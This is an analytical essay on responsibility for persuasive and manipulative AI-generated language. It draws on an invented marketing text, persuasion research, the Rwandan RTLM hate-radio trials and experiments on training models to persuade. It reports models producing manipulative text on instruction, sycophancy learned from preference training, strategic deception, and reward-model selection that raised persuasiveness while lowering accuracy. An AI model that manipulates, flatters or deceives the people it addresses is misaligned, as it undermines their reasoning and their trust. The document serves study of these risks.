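# Responsibility for the Persuasive and Manipulative Effects of AI-Generated Language

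## How language changes minds, and who can be responsible for it

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use them to write advertisements, answer customers, draft political messages and hold conversations, and some of that text changes what people believe or do. When a human salesman misleads a customer, legal and ethical analysis starts with the salesman and then considers his employer. Generated text often has no single speaker. Several companies contribute to it, and sometimes nobody at any of them has read it before the customer does.

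Take an invented example. A woman named Dana receives this text message:

> Hi Dana! More than 300 homes near you switched to ClearTap filters this year. Water scientist Dr Amir Shah recommends ClearTap for families. Without a filter you are losing about £14 a month on bottled water. Our introductory price ends tonight.

Four parties are involved. The *developer* is the company that trained the language model (European Union law says "provider"). The *deployer* is the company or person that puts the model to use and sets its instructions. Here it is a software firm whose product writes marketing messages for shops. The *client*, here the seller of the filters, is the customer who has text generated to influence other people. Dana is the *recipient*. One party can hold two roles, as when a developer runs its own chatbot and so is also the deployer. Many chatbot conversations have no client.

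Suppose Dr Shah does not exist, the price will be the same tomorrow, and Dana buys a filter she has no use for. Whether anyone wronged her, and who, depends partly on what in the message persuaded her.

### What changes a mind

If Dr Shah's name persuades people, it does so through *source credibility*, the tendency to give more weight to a message when we trust the person or organisation behind it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students at Yale identical articles and changed only the name printed at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. Across four topics, the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position,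 minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students scored about equally well on a factual quiz whichever name they saw, so the name affected whether they accepted the article's position but not how much they learned from it.

Four weeks later the gap had almost closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect, and the main analysis in this study included only 61 students. The study also had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether trusted sources increase belief or distrusted ones reduce it. The difference matters for Dana because, if distrusted sources reduce belief,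 a company can make a message more persuasive by hiding who sent it, without inventing a scientist.

How much Dr Shah influences Dana also depends on how hard Dana is thinking. This idea is central to the *elaboration likelihood model* of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. On the *central route*, people weigh the arguments. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on a simple cue, such as an expert's title or a likeable face. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 students a recording that argued for a compulsory exam before graduation. Half the students believed the exam might start the next year, and half believed it would start in ten years. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong (statistics from other universities)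 or weak (anecdotes about a friend), and whether the supposed author was a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a high school class. The strength of the arguments made more difference to the students who might have to sit the exam, while the author's expertise made a significant difference only to the students who would not have to sit it.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) showed students a magazine advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor. Students who expected to choose a razor to take home responded more to the quality of the arguments, while those who did not responded more to whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. In their earlier experiment with shampoo, however, attractive endorsers helped even among students with a stake in the product, probably because the endorsers'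 hair was itself evidence that the shampoo worked. So nobody can sort the sentences of a message into arguments and cues just by reading them. But a deployer that knows which recipients are busy or indifferent knows roughly where a cue will have the most effect.

The sentence about "losing" £14 a month is an example of *framing*, the choice between descriptions of the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme and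 a one-in-three chance of nobody dying under the second. Only 22% of them chose the first. Both descriptions are accurate, so framing is difficult to address with a rule that prohibits only lies.

People also treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible, a habit the psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised under the name *social proof*. A diner relies on it when he picks the full restaurant over the empty one next door, and the model's claim about 300 homes near Dana appeals to the same habit. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, lists "social conformity pressure" as a manipulative strategy, alongside threats and fearmongering. That classification does not seem to fit every case. Dana has learned something relevant if 300 households with the same tap water really did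 buy the filter, but not if the model made the number up.

These accounts all describe effects on recipients, whereas Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how recipients respond. Over the years people learn what sellers want and which tactics they use, and they draw on that knowledge to cope with the next attempt. A shopper who has seen a dozen "last chance" sales, for example, ignores the next one. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, showed that this knowledge does not always produce resistance, because thinking about a seller's tactic can lead consumers to rate the seller and the offer more favourably when the tactic is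 credible.

The model affects how much anyone can expect of Dana, because she can use what she knows about sellers only if she can tell that a seller is writing to her. A clear label on an advertisement made to look like an article can activate this knowledge and weaken the advertisement's effect. When a message's commercial purpose is hidden, she loses that protection, and it is harder to say that she should have known better.

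### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Some writers use the word only for appeals to reason, but most AI researchers use it in the broader sense because, in experiments, both people and models mix good arguments with other methods. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which a person could at least in theory refuse, from coercion, which works through threats or incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse.

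*Rational persuasion* relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that the recipient can examine. So on El-Sayed and colleagues' account, a correct argument does not qualify if it is in technical language that the recipient cannot follow. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the recipient's reasoning. It can work outside a person's awareness, or by stirring up a fear or desire that the person notices but that runs against their considered judgement. For example, Dana may know that the word "tonight" is making her anxious and still hurry.

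*Deception* is causing a false belief on purpose. This definition is hard to apply to language models because philosophers disagree about whether a model can have purposes or beliefs at all. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) drop the requirement of purpose and count any influence that works by producing false beliefs. They concede that this groups models that invent facts at random with models that produce falsehoods when instructions or rewards favour them, and they reserve the term "strategic deception" for the latter. (Whether manipulation requires intent is similarly disputed, and European regulators have had to take a side.) The drawback for assigning responsibility is that, without purpose in the definition, we can say that the message deceived Dana without saying that anyone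 deceived her.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and most advertising falls somewhere between them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames a client about their body. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts, where statements that are all true create a false overall impression.

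Manipulation can involve two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, whether or not the attempt succeeds. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows if it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that manipulation always involves process harm because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if the person's belief or behaviour changes and the change is bad for them. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, a model might use good evidence to convince someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

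If Dana deletes the message unread, she has suffered neither process harm nor outcome harm. If she reads it, worries about the deadline and decides against buying the filter, she has lost no money but, on this view, has still suffered process harm. To prove process harm, a critic needs the message and perhaps the instructions behind it, while proving outcome harm also requires evidence that the message changed what Dana did.

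### How a model comes to write this way

A language model can learn to persuade without being explicitly taught to. Jones and Bergen list three reasons why a model's text may look persuasive or deceptive: its original training text contained examples of such writing, later training rewarded it, or the model is following an instruction in its prompt. Different parties control these stages.

The developer carries out the first stage, *pretraining*, by feeding the model hundreds of billions of words or more and adjusting it until it predicts them well. People wrote some of those words to sell, convert or win an argument. A model that predicts advertisements well has to reproduce their patterns, such as citing an expert early and ending with a deadline. The developer chooses and filters the text, though no one on its staff could read more than a small fraction of it. The breadth of the text also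 helps the model persuade, since it may produce an obscure fact or a stock counterargument that a human persuader would not know.

Next, the developer usually trains the model on human preferences. Paid raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they pick. Even if the raters' instructions don't cover persuasion, the model can learn *sycophancy*, the tendency to match the user's view whether or not it is correct, because people tend to like replies that agree with them.

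Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, looked for traces of this in style. They took posts from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds and had three models, all old by then (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), write counterarguments. Nearly every generated reply expressed trust in the other person, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective". In human replies that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine features measured. In 83% of cases, paid readers judged the generated reply more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the models' style to preference training. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished chat models with people, which cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of pretraining. Their readers were also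 guessing what would persuade somebody else.

A developer can also reward a model directly for changing minds, and researchers have measured the effects of such training. A developer that does this intends the persuasion rather than just allowing it. If the developer publishes the model for download, a deployer can train it this way too, and takes over that part of the developer's control.

The deployer then writes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request and that the recipient usually never sees. A few lines can greatly change what the model writes. In experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro one of two kinds of system prompt. One told it to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. The other gave it the hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The model produced manipulative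 text when instructed to. In Dana's case, the system prompt might tell the model to keep the message short and friendly, mention the customer's area, and end with a reason to act today.

Finally, the client places an order, supplies the product details, the price and the list of phone numbers, and decides whether anyone reads the messages before they go out. Dana controls only what she does with the message, and she decides that without seeing any of the earlier steps.

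The sentence "Our introductory price ends tonight" could therefore have come about in several ways, and Dana would read the same words in each case. The client may have typed a false deadline into the order form. The deployer may have asked for urgency in the system prompt, leading the model to invent a deadline for a client that had none. Or no one may have asked for urgency, and the model wrote the line because so many advertisements in its training text end like that.

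### What responsibility requires

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details of responsibility, but a few conditions recur: the person must have helped cause the outcome, had control over what they did, and either known what they were doing or been able to foresee where it might lead. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) formalizes a version of these conditions. Under its definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that another available action would have let it avoid being responsible. The paper acknowledges that this definition is circular, because the last condition refers to responsibility. That condition also depends only on what the agent believed. Foreseeability is a stricter standard because it also applies to a company that did not know but should have known.

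Causal contribution rules out few parties in Dana's case, because the message would not have existed without the developer's model, the deployer's marketing tool and the client. Causal contribution is also the hardest condition to prove for outcome harm, because persuasion research measures effects on groups. The Yale experiment shows that a trusted name persuaded more students than a distrusted one, but not which of the persuaded students would have kept their views had the name been different. It is similarly hard to show that the message caused Dana's purchase, because some people would have bought the filter anyway. One solution is to count anything that raises the probability of an outcome as a cause. This makes the link to the message easier to establish, but it also counts everyone who raised the probability, even slightly, as a cause.

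Control and knowledge distinguish the parties better, though a party can have one without the other. Suppose the deployer used the system prompt to request a reason to act today, and the client never set a deadline. The deployer chose urgency but did not know the client's prices. The client knew that no deadline existed but did not choose the sentence and never read it. The developer had never heard of ClearTap or Dana. No company both knew the deadline was false and chose to state it, so none of them lied in the ordinary sense. If the client had typed in the false deadline itself, it would clearly be responsible, even if a model polished the wording, because it would have knowingly acted to cause the message.

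Who is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility at issue. *Moral blame* is a judgment that someone deserves reproach for what they did, so it depends heavily on what they knew and could control. *Legal liability* is a decision by a court or regulator about who must pay, stop or accept a penalty. It can accompany blame but doesn't require it. For example, an employer may have to compensate a customer for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. A *forward-looking duty* is an obligation to act to prevent harm. A deployer can have a duty to test its product for invented deadlines even if no customer has yet received one and blame for any particular deadline would be hard to assign.

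In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the central worry the *responsibility gap*. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that no one may have enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and finds that developers, deployers and users all lack complete control of them. On this view, society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

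An older problem, which political theorists and business ethicists call the *problem of many hands*, adds to this difficulty. In large organisations, many small contributions can together produce a bad result, though none is enough to make its author clearly responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) also describes a "problem of many things", in which several interacting technologies make it even harder to find who should answer for the result. Dana's message involves both problems, since the system prompt, the client's order and the model's own habits all shaped one sentence.

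Some scholars doubt that there is a gap. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* reports their argument that moral institutions are flexible and can adapt to new technology as they have before. That seems right for legal liability, because a legislature can decide who pays. Proposals range from vicarious responsibility, the principle behind the employer's case, to legal personhood for AI systems. But a statute cannot make someone deserve moral blame, and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on how to solve that part of the problem.

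Complete control is a demanding test, however, and people don't apply it to ordinary advertising. An agency does not control the newspaper that prints its copy or the shopper who believes it, yet most people would still hold someone responsible for its false claims. Partial control and a foreseeable risk are usually enough to give a company some responsibility. Developers know that their models produce false statements, and a firm that sells urgent marketing copy can guess that some of the urgency will be false.

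A duty to prevent harm also changes why it matters that several companies contributed. The developer could train the model not to invent offers, the deployer could check every deadline against the client's price list, and the client could read a sample of the messages before sending them. Any one of these might have spared Dana the false deadline. But each company can assume that another is doing the checking, and unless a law or contract assigns the job, it may well go undone.

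## Hate radio in Rwanda and the guilt of those who ran it

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many members of the Hutu majority who opposed the killing. Presenters on a private radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), encouraged the killers. An international court later imprisoned one of the station's founders for failing to stop other people's broadcasts. His responsibility and that of the presenters depends partly on how much the broadcasts changed listeners' behavior, and researchers have disagreed about the power of propaganda for about a century.

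### From powerful propaganda to limited effects

During the First World War, governments on both sides used posters, newspapers and atrocity stories to keep their populations fighting. Many writers concluded afterwards that a skilled propagandist could put almost any idea into the public's head. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), ranked propaganda alongside armies and economic pressure as a means of waging war. Later scholars called the crudest version of this belief in propaganda's power the *hypodermic needle* model, because it treats a message as an injection that works on everyone who receives it.

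The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues tested this belief in the 1940 US presidential election by repeatedly interviewing the same 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, between May and November. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that the campaign mostly strengthened preferences people already had, and that only about 8% switched sides. Many voters also got their political news from acquaintances who followed the campaign closely. Lazarsfeld called these acquaintances *opinion leaders*, and the route from the media through them to everyone else became known as the *two-step flow*.

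Critics of this "limited effects" research replied that two rival campaigns might each persuade voters but cancel each other out. Randomised experiments can test this, because an opponent does not know which voters a campaign has contacted and so cannot aim its replies at them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. Their best estimate was that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They attribute this to party labels, which decide most people's votes, and to weeks of news coverage in which voters have already heard both sides. Contact did change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

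They also found an exception. One canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters its message moved, and then concentrated on them. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The average effect can therefore be zero even when some people are quite persuadable. This matters for responsibility because a persuader who has run the tests knows who those people are.

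Conditions in Rwanda were very different. Radio was the only source of news for most people, many of whom could not read a newspaper, and the army and militias were killing Hutu who argued against the new government. Some foreign stations were still on the air, but listeners heard nothing like the balanced argument of an American election. A finding of no effect in Ohio or Pennsylvania is therefore weak evidence about the effect of RTLM.

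### How much of the violence the station caused

RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. Li (2004) describes how skilfully its presenters built a relationship with their listeners and made the station part of everyday life. They called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. After attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April 1994 and extremists took over the government, the presenters made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property.

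A simple comparison of villages with and without reception would mislead, because RTLM's founders may have put their transmitters in places where people already hated Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to avoid this problem. He entered the positions of RTLM's two transmitters and a detailed map of the terrain into radio engineering software, and calculated what share of each village could receive the signal. He then compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were mostly a matter of luck, because hills happened to block the signal to some villages and not others.

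To measure violence, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people prosecuted by each village's *gacaca* court, a local court that Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. Across 1,065 villages, full reception of RTLM was associated with 62–69% more prosecutions than no reception. Reception also raised militia violence in villages up to 10 kilometres away, including those that could not hear the station. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many people would have taken part without the broadcasts, and attributed about 51,000 participants, or roughly 10% of the total, to the station. The share was 29% for organised militia violence and 6.5% for violence by other civilians.

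As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same analysis for the government station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, and found no effect. So a radio signal alone was not enough to raise violence. But the analysis uses prosecutions to count killers and predicted reception to measure listening, and both are imperfect. His estimate that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths also assumes that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

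The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular image of a "radio machete" in 2007. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, he argues that killing took place across the country, though the signal probably did not reach all of it. Nor did violence start earliest where reception was likely to have been best. Of the 34 RTLM transcripts he examined, only four came from the month when most of the killing happened, and the most inflammatory broadcasts seem to have come later. The station's range is also disputed. The government data Yanagizawa-Drott used list a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, but a radio technician testified at the founders' trial that the transmitter there was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. If the technician was right, the reception map behind the 10% estimate shows too much coverage.

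Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men approached them in person. Convicts have reasons to lie about this, but blaming the radio would arguably have served them better than denying its influence.

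These interviews can be partly reconciled with the 10% estimate. If a broadcast emboldened a militia leader to go from house to house recruiting, his recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour persuaded them. This is Lazarsfeld's two-step flow, and it would also explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found that violence spread to villages without radio reception. Straus concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, including attacks in and around the capital after presenters read out names and places. He kept that conclusion when the essay collection *Media and Mass Atrocity* republished the study as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

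*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, a later reanalysis publicised by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that a map of radio signals is a poor guide to what Rwandans listened to. It also reports that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages held out of the analysis. This weakens confidence in the 10% figure but does not show that the effect was zero, because a real cause can add little to a prediction when other factors, such as local politics, account for most of the differences between villages.

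The 10% estimate, like the result of the Yale experiment on trusted names, applies to a group, so it cannot show that RTLM caused any particular killing. But an effect that political scientists would call marginal can be enormous in total when so many people are involved.

### Changing what people think is expected of them

The broadcasts may have changed behaviour without changing many people's views of Tutsi. Ten years after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a related possibility using a radio drama designed to reduce prejudice. She randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year either to this drama, about two villages in conflict, or to a drama about health (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, 2009).

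The reconciliation drama changed listeners' view of *social norms*, meaning what people around them do and approve of, on subjects such as marriage between groups and voicing disagreement, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. It also changed their behaviour. When the researchers gave each group of listeners a stereo and recordings of the programme to share, those who had heard the health drama tended to hand control to a local leader, while those who had heard the reconciliation drama were more likely to argue about it and propose managing it together.

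A peacetime drama is very different from a call to kill, whose effects no experiment could ethically test. But Paluck's result fits the accounts of some of Straus's interviewees, who said RTLM told them who held power and what the authorities wanted. A person who privately doubts that his neighbour is a threat may still join a manhunt if he thinks everybody else has. Asking listeners only whether they agreed with the presenters would miss this kind of influence.

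### A crime that is complete when the words go out

In December 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a court set up by the United Nations, convicted three men in what became known as the Media Trial. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer, had helped to found RTLM. Hassan Ngeze edited a newspaper called *Kangura*. All three appealed, and in November 2007 the appeal judges threw out much of the verdict. The ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007) lists what survived:

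| Defendant | Main convictions reversed | Convictions upheld | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Genocide, conspiracy, extermination, and incitement through his own acts | Incitement and persecution, for failing to stop RTLM broadcasts after 6 April 1994 | Life, cut to 30 years |
| Barayagwiza | Everything based on RTLM; conspiracy; incitement through his political party | Instigating genocide and persecution by militias; his part in extermination | 35 years, cut to 32 |
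| Ngeze | Conspiracy, persecution, and instigating genocide through *Kangura* | Incitement through *Kangura* in 1994; aiding genocide and extermination at roadblocks | Life, cut to 35 years |

The case of Ngeze's newspaper, *Kangura*, shows most clearly how the law treats the effect of words. The ICTR's appeal judgment, *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), distinguishes *instigation* from *direct and public incitement to commit genocide*. To convict someone of instigating genocide, a court must find that the words contributed substantially to actual killings. Incitement is an *inchoate* offence, which means that the speaker is guilty even if nobody acts on the words. The prosecution had not proved that *Kangura* contributed significantly to the killing, so the judges overturned Ngeze's conviction for instigating genocide through it. They upheld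 his conviction for incitement because three of the newspaper's 1994 articles called for genocide, and he had written two of them.

The diplomats who drafted the Genocide Convention in 1948 chose this rule deliberately. The United States proposed leaving incitement out, but the proposal lost by 27 votes to 16. Many of its opponents argued that a treaty meant to prevent genocide had to let courts act before anyone had died. In the terms used earlier for manipulation, the drafters made a process harm punishable even if no outcome harm followed.

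To keep the offence from covering all offensive speech, the law requires that the speaker intend genocide and that the call be direct. Hate speech alone does not qualify, nor does a vague suggestion. A call can, however, be direct without being explicit. The judges asked what the words meant to Rwandans who heard them at the time, including whether listeners would at once have understood a euphemism as a call to kill. On this test they decided that RTLM's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up hatred but were not direct incitement, whereas some broadcasts after that date were. They also accepted that the later broadcasts had contributed significantly to the killing.

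### Guilty of other people's broadcasts

The judges found no evidence that Nahimana had played an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April, so they reversed his conviction for genocide. They upheld his conviction for incitement under the doctrine of *superior responsibility*, which holds a person responsible for crimes by subordinates if he had *effective control* over them, knew or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes.

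The judges rejected the argument by Nahimana's lawyers that he could be held responsible only if he personally knew what the presenters were saying. They held that general information is enough if it puts a superior on notice of possible crimes, even without details. They also held that the trial court did not have to specify what he should have done, since it had found that he did nothing.

Nahimana's control over the station was harder to establish. The judges accepted that a seat on a board does not prove control by itself, though it can do so in combination with other evidence. For the period before April, the trial court had relied on his membership of the station's steering committee, his control of its finances and editorial policy, and his role in meetings with the information ministry. For the months of the genocide, it cited an occasion when he had apparently got the station to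 stop attacking the UN peacekeepers and their commander, Roméo Dallaire, on air. If he could do that, he could presumably have tried to protect the Tutsi too. His lawyers replied that the army was running the station by then, and that the story was hearsay collected years later. The appeal judges nevertheless thought the trial court could reasonably find that he still had control.

Barayagwiza escaped conviction for RTLM's broadcasts because the judges did not find that he controlled the staff when the station aired the criminal ones. They accepted that he had control until 6 April, but the broadcasts up to then were not direct incitement. The broadcasts after that date were criminal, but the prosecution had not proved that he still had control.

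The power to stop a broadcast is also not enough by itself to make someone guilty of the broadcasters' crimes. Dallaire had asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and officials decided against it. Opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. One can blame the United States for that decision, but the presenters were not its subordinates, and it was not guilty of their crimes.

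### When the listener makes up his own mind

The people who killed also made a choice. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not restrict speech merely because it gives people false beliefs, or because it leads them to do harm by convincing them that the harmful act is worth doing. In his view, autonomous people see themselves as entitled to weigh reasons and decide what to believe, so they could not accept a government's power to shield them from bad arguments. If a listener judges an argument good and acts on it, the listener's judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution.

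Scanlon was writing about legal restrictions, but his reasoning extends naturally to blame. It does not protect someone who hands out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because that person has supplied a means of killing and so done more than offer reasons. Scanlon also made an exception for circumstances in which people cannot think properly, as when someone falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre.

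Much of what RTLM did falls outside his protection. Reading out people's names and addresses gave listeners a means of finding them. Warning Hutu listeners that they would count as accomplices of the enemy if they refused to take part was a threat. Even the message that nobody would be punished was more than an argument, because people treated the station as the voice of the government, and a government makes punishment less likely by announcing that there will be none.

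That leaves the listener who was neither threatened nor panicked, but found the presenters' case for killing convincing. Scanlon's 1972 principle seems to protect the speech that convinced him, if it did nothing more than persuade. The law of incitement does not protect it if the call was direct and the speaker intended genocide. I find it difficult to see why the law should follow Scanlon's principle here, since a person who freely chooses to kill and the person who urged him to do it can both be fully responsible.

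Scanlon later abandoned the principle. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979) he accepted that it was too rigid, since it would rule out even reasonable laws against deceptive advertising. He proposed weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders instead. The change makes a large difference in Rwanda, where most of the people who died were bystanders to the broadcasts, because respect for the listeners' autonomy is a poor reason to leave the Tutsi unprotected.

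### What carries over to generated text

A deployer of a language model often has more control over its output than Nahimana had over presenters during a war. It can rewrite the system prompt, block certain messages or switch the product off. The rule about knowledge also applies well here. A marketing firm that has received several complaints about invented deadlines has reason to know that its model invents them, even if nobody there has read the message to Dana. If the firm also tests which customers respond to urgency, as the canvassers tested their voters, it can foresee even more.

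Barayagwiza's acquittal over RTLM has a parallel in AI models that anyone can download. The developer has full control while it trains the model but almost none once other people are running copies. If responsibility depended only on control at the moment the harmful text appeared, the developer would rarely be responsible for that text. A duty to test the model before release would fill part of that gap, but a separate rule would have to impose it.

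The criminal doctrine does not transfer to AI-generated language. A superior answers for a subordinate's crime, and incitement to genocide requires someone who intends genocide. Whether a model can intend anything is disputed, so if no human at the developer, the deployer or the client meant to mislead Dana, there may be no wrong of this kind that a manager failed to stop. RTLM's staff and founders also shared political aims, while the companies behind a sales message may share only a contract. The appeal judges thought even shared political aims were insufficient proof of a conspiracy.

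The harm also differs in scale. States agreed to punish incitement without proof of any result because they feared the destruction of a people. That justification does not apply to a misleading water-filter advertisement. To penalise a manipulative message that persuaded no one, a regulator needs a rule written for that purpose, with a much milder penalty.

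## Training a model on persuasive text

Language models can persuade without special training, so a developer that trains one to persuade is responsible mainly for the extra persuasion the training adds and any side effects the developer could have foreseen.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with AI models changed people's political views, using three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

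### Copying good conversations or choosing good replies

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive by training it to imitate chosen examples. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment to fine-tune two sizes of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

The other method used a reward model. The researchers knew how far each participant's opinion had moved in 56,283 earlier conversations. They trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how far the participant's opinion would move. Then, at each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment), the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

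Without either method, the Llama models moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points. The reward model added 2.32 points, an improvement of about a third. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The reward model made the smaller Llama, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

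The reward model selected from the replies the persuading model wrote, without changing that model. Anyone who can request several replies and has data on what worked before can therefore use the same method. The researchers added a reward model to GPT-4.5 and to xAI's Grok 3 without access to their inner workings. The software firm behind Dana's text message could generate a dozen drafts, score each using data on past sales and send the highest-scoring one. In that case the deployer would have chosen to optimise for persuasion, and the developer might never find out.

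The biggest gain came from an update to GPT-4o, which made more difference than building a system specifically to persuade. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By comparison, the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. They could not see what OpenAI had changed in the training between the two versions.

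### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, gender and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

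The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out the participant's own views before arguing both worked less well than the simple instruction. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Some of this could be due to other features of fact-heavy replies, since the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims.

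They then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
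|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the larger Llama to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

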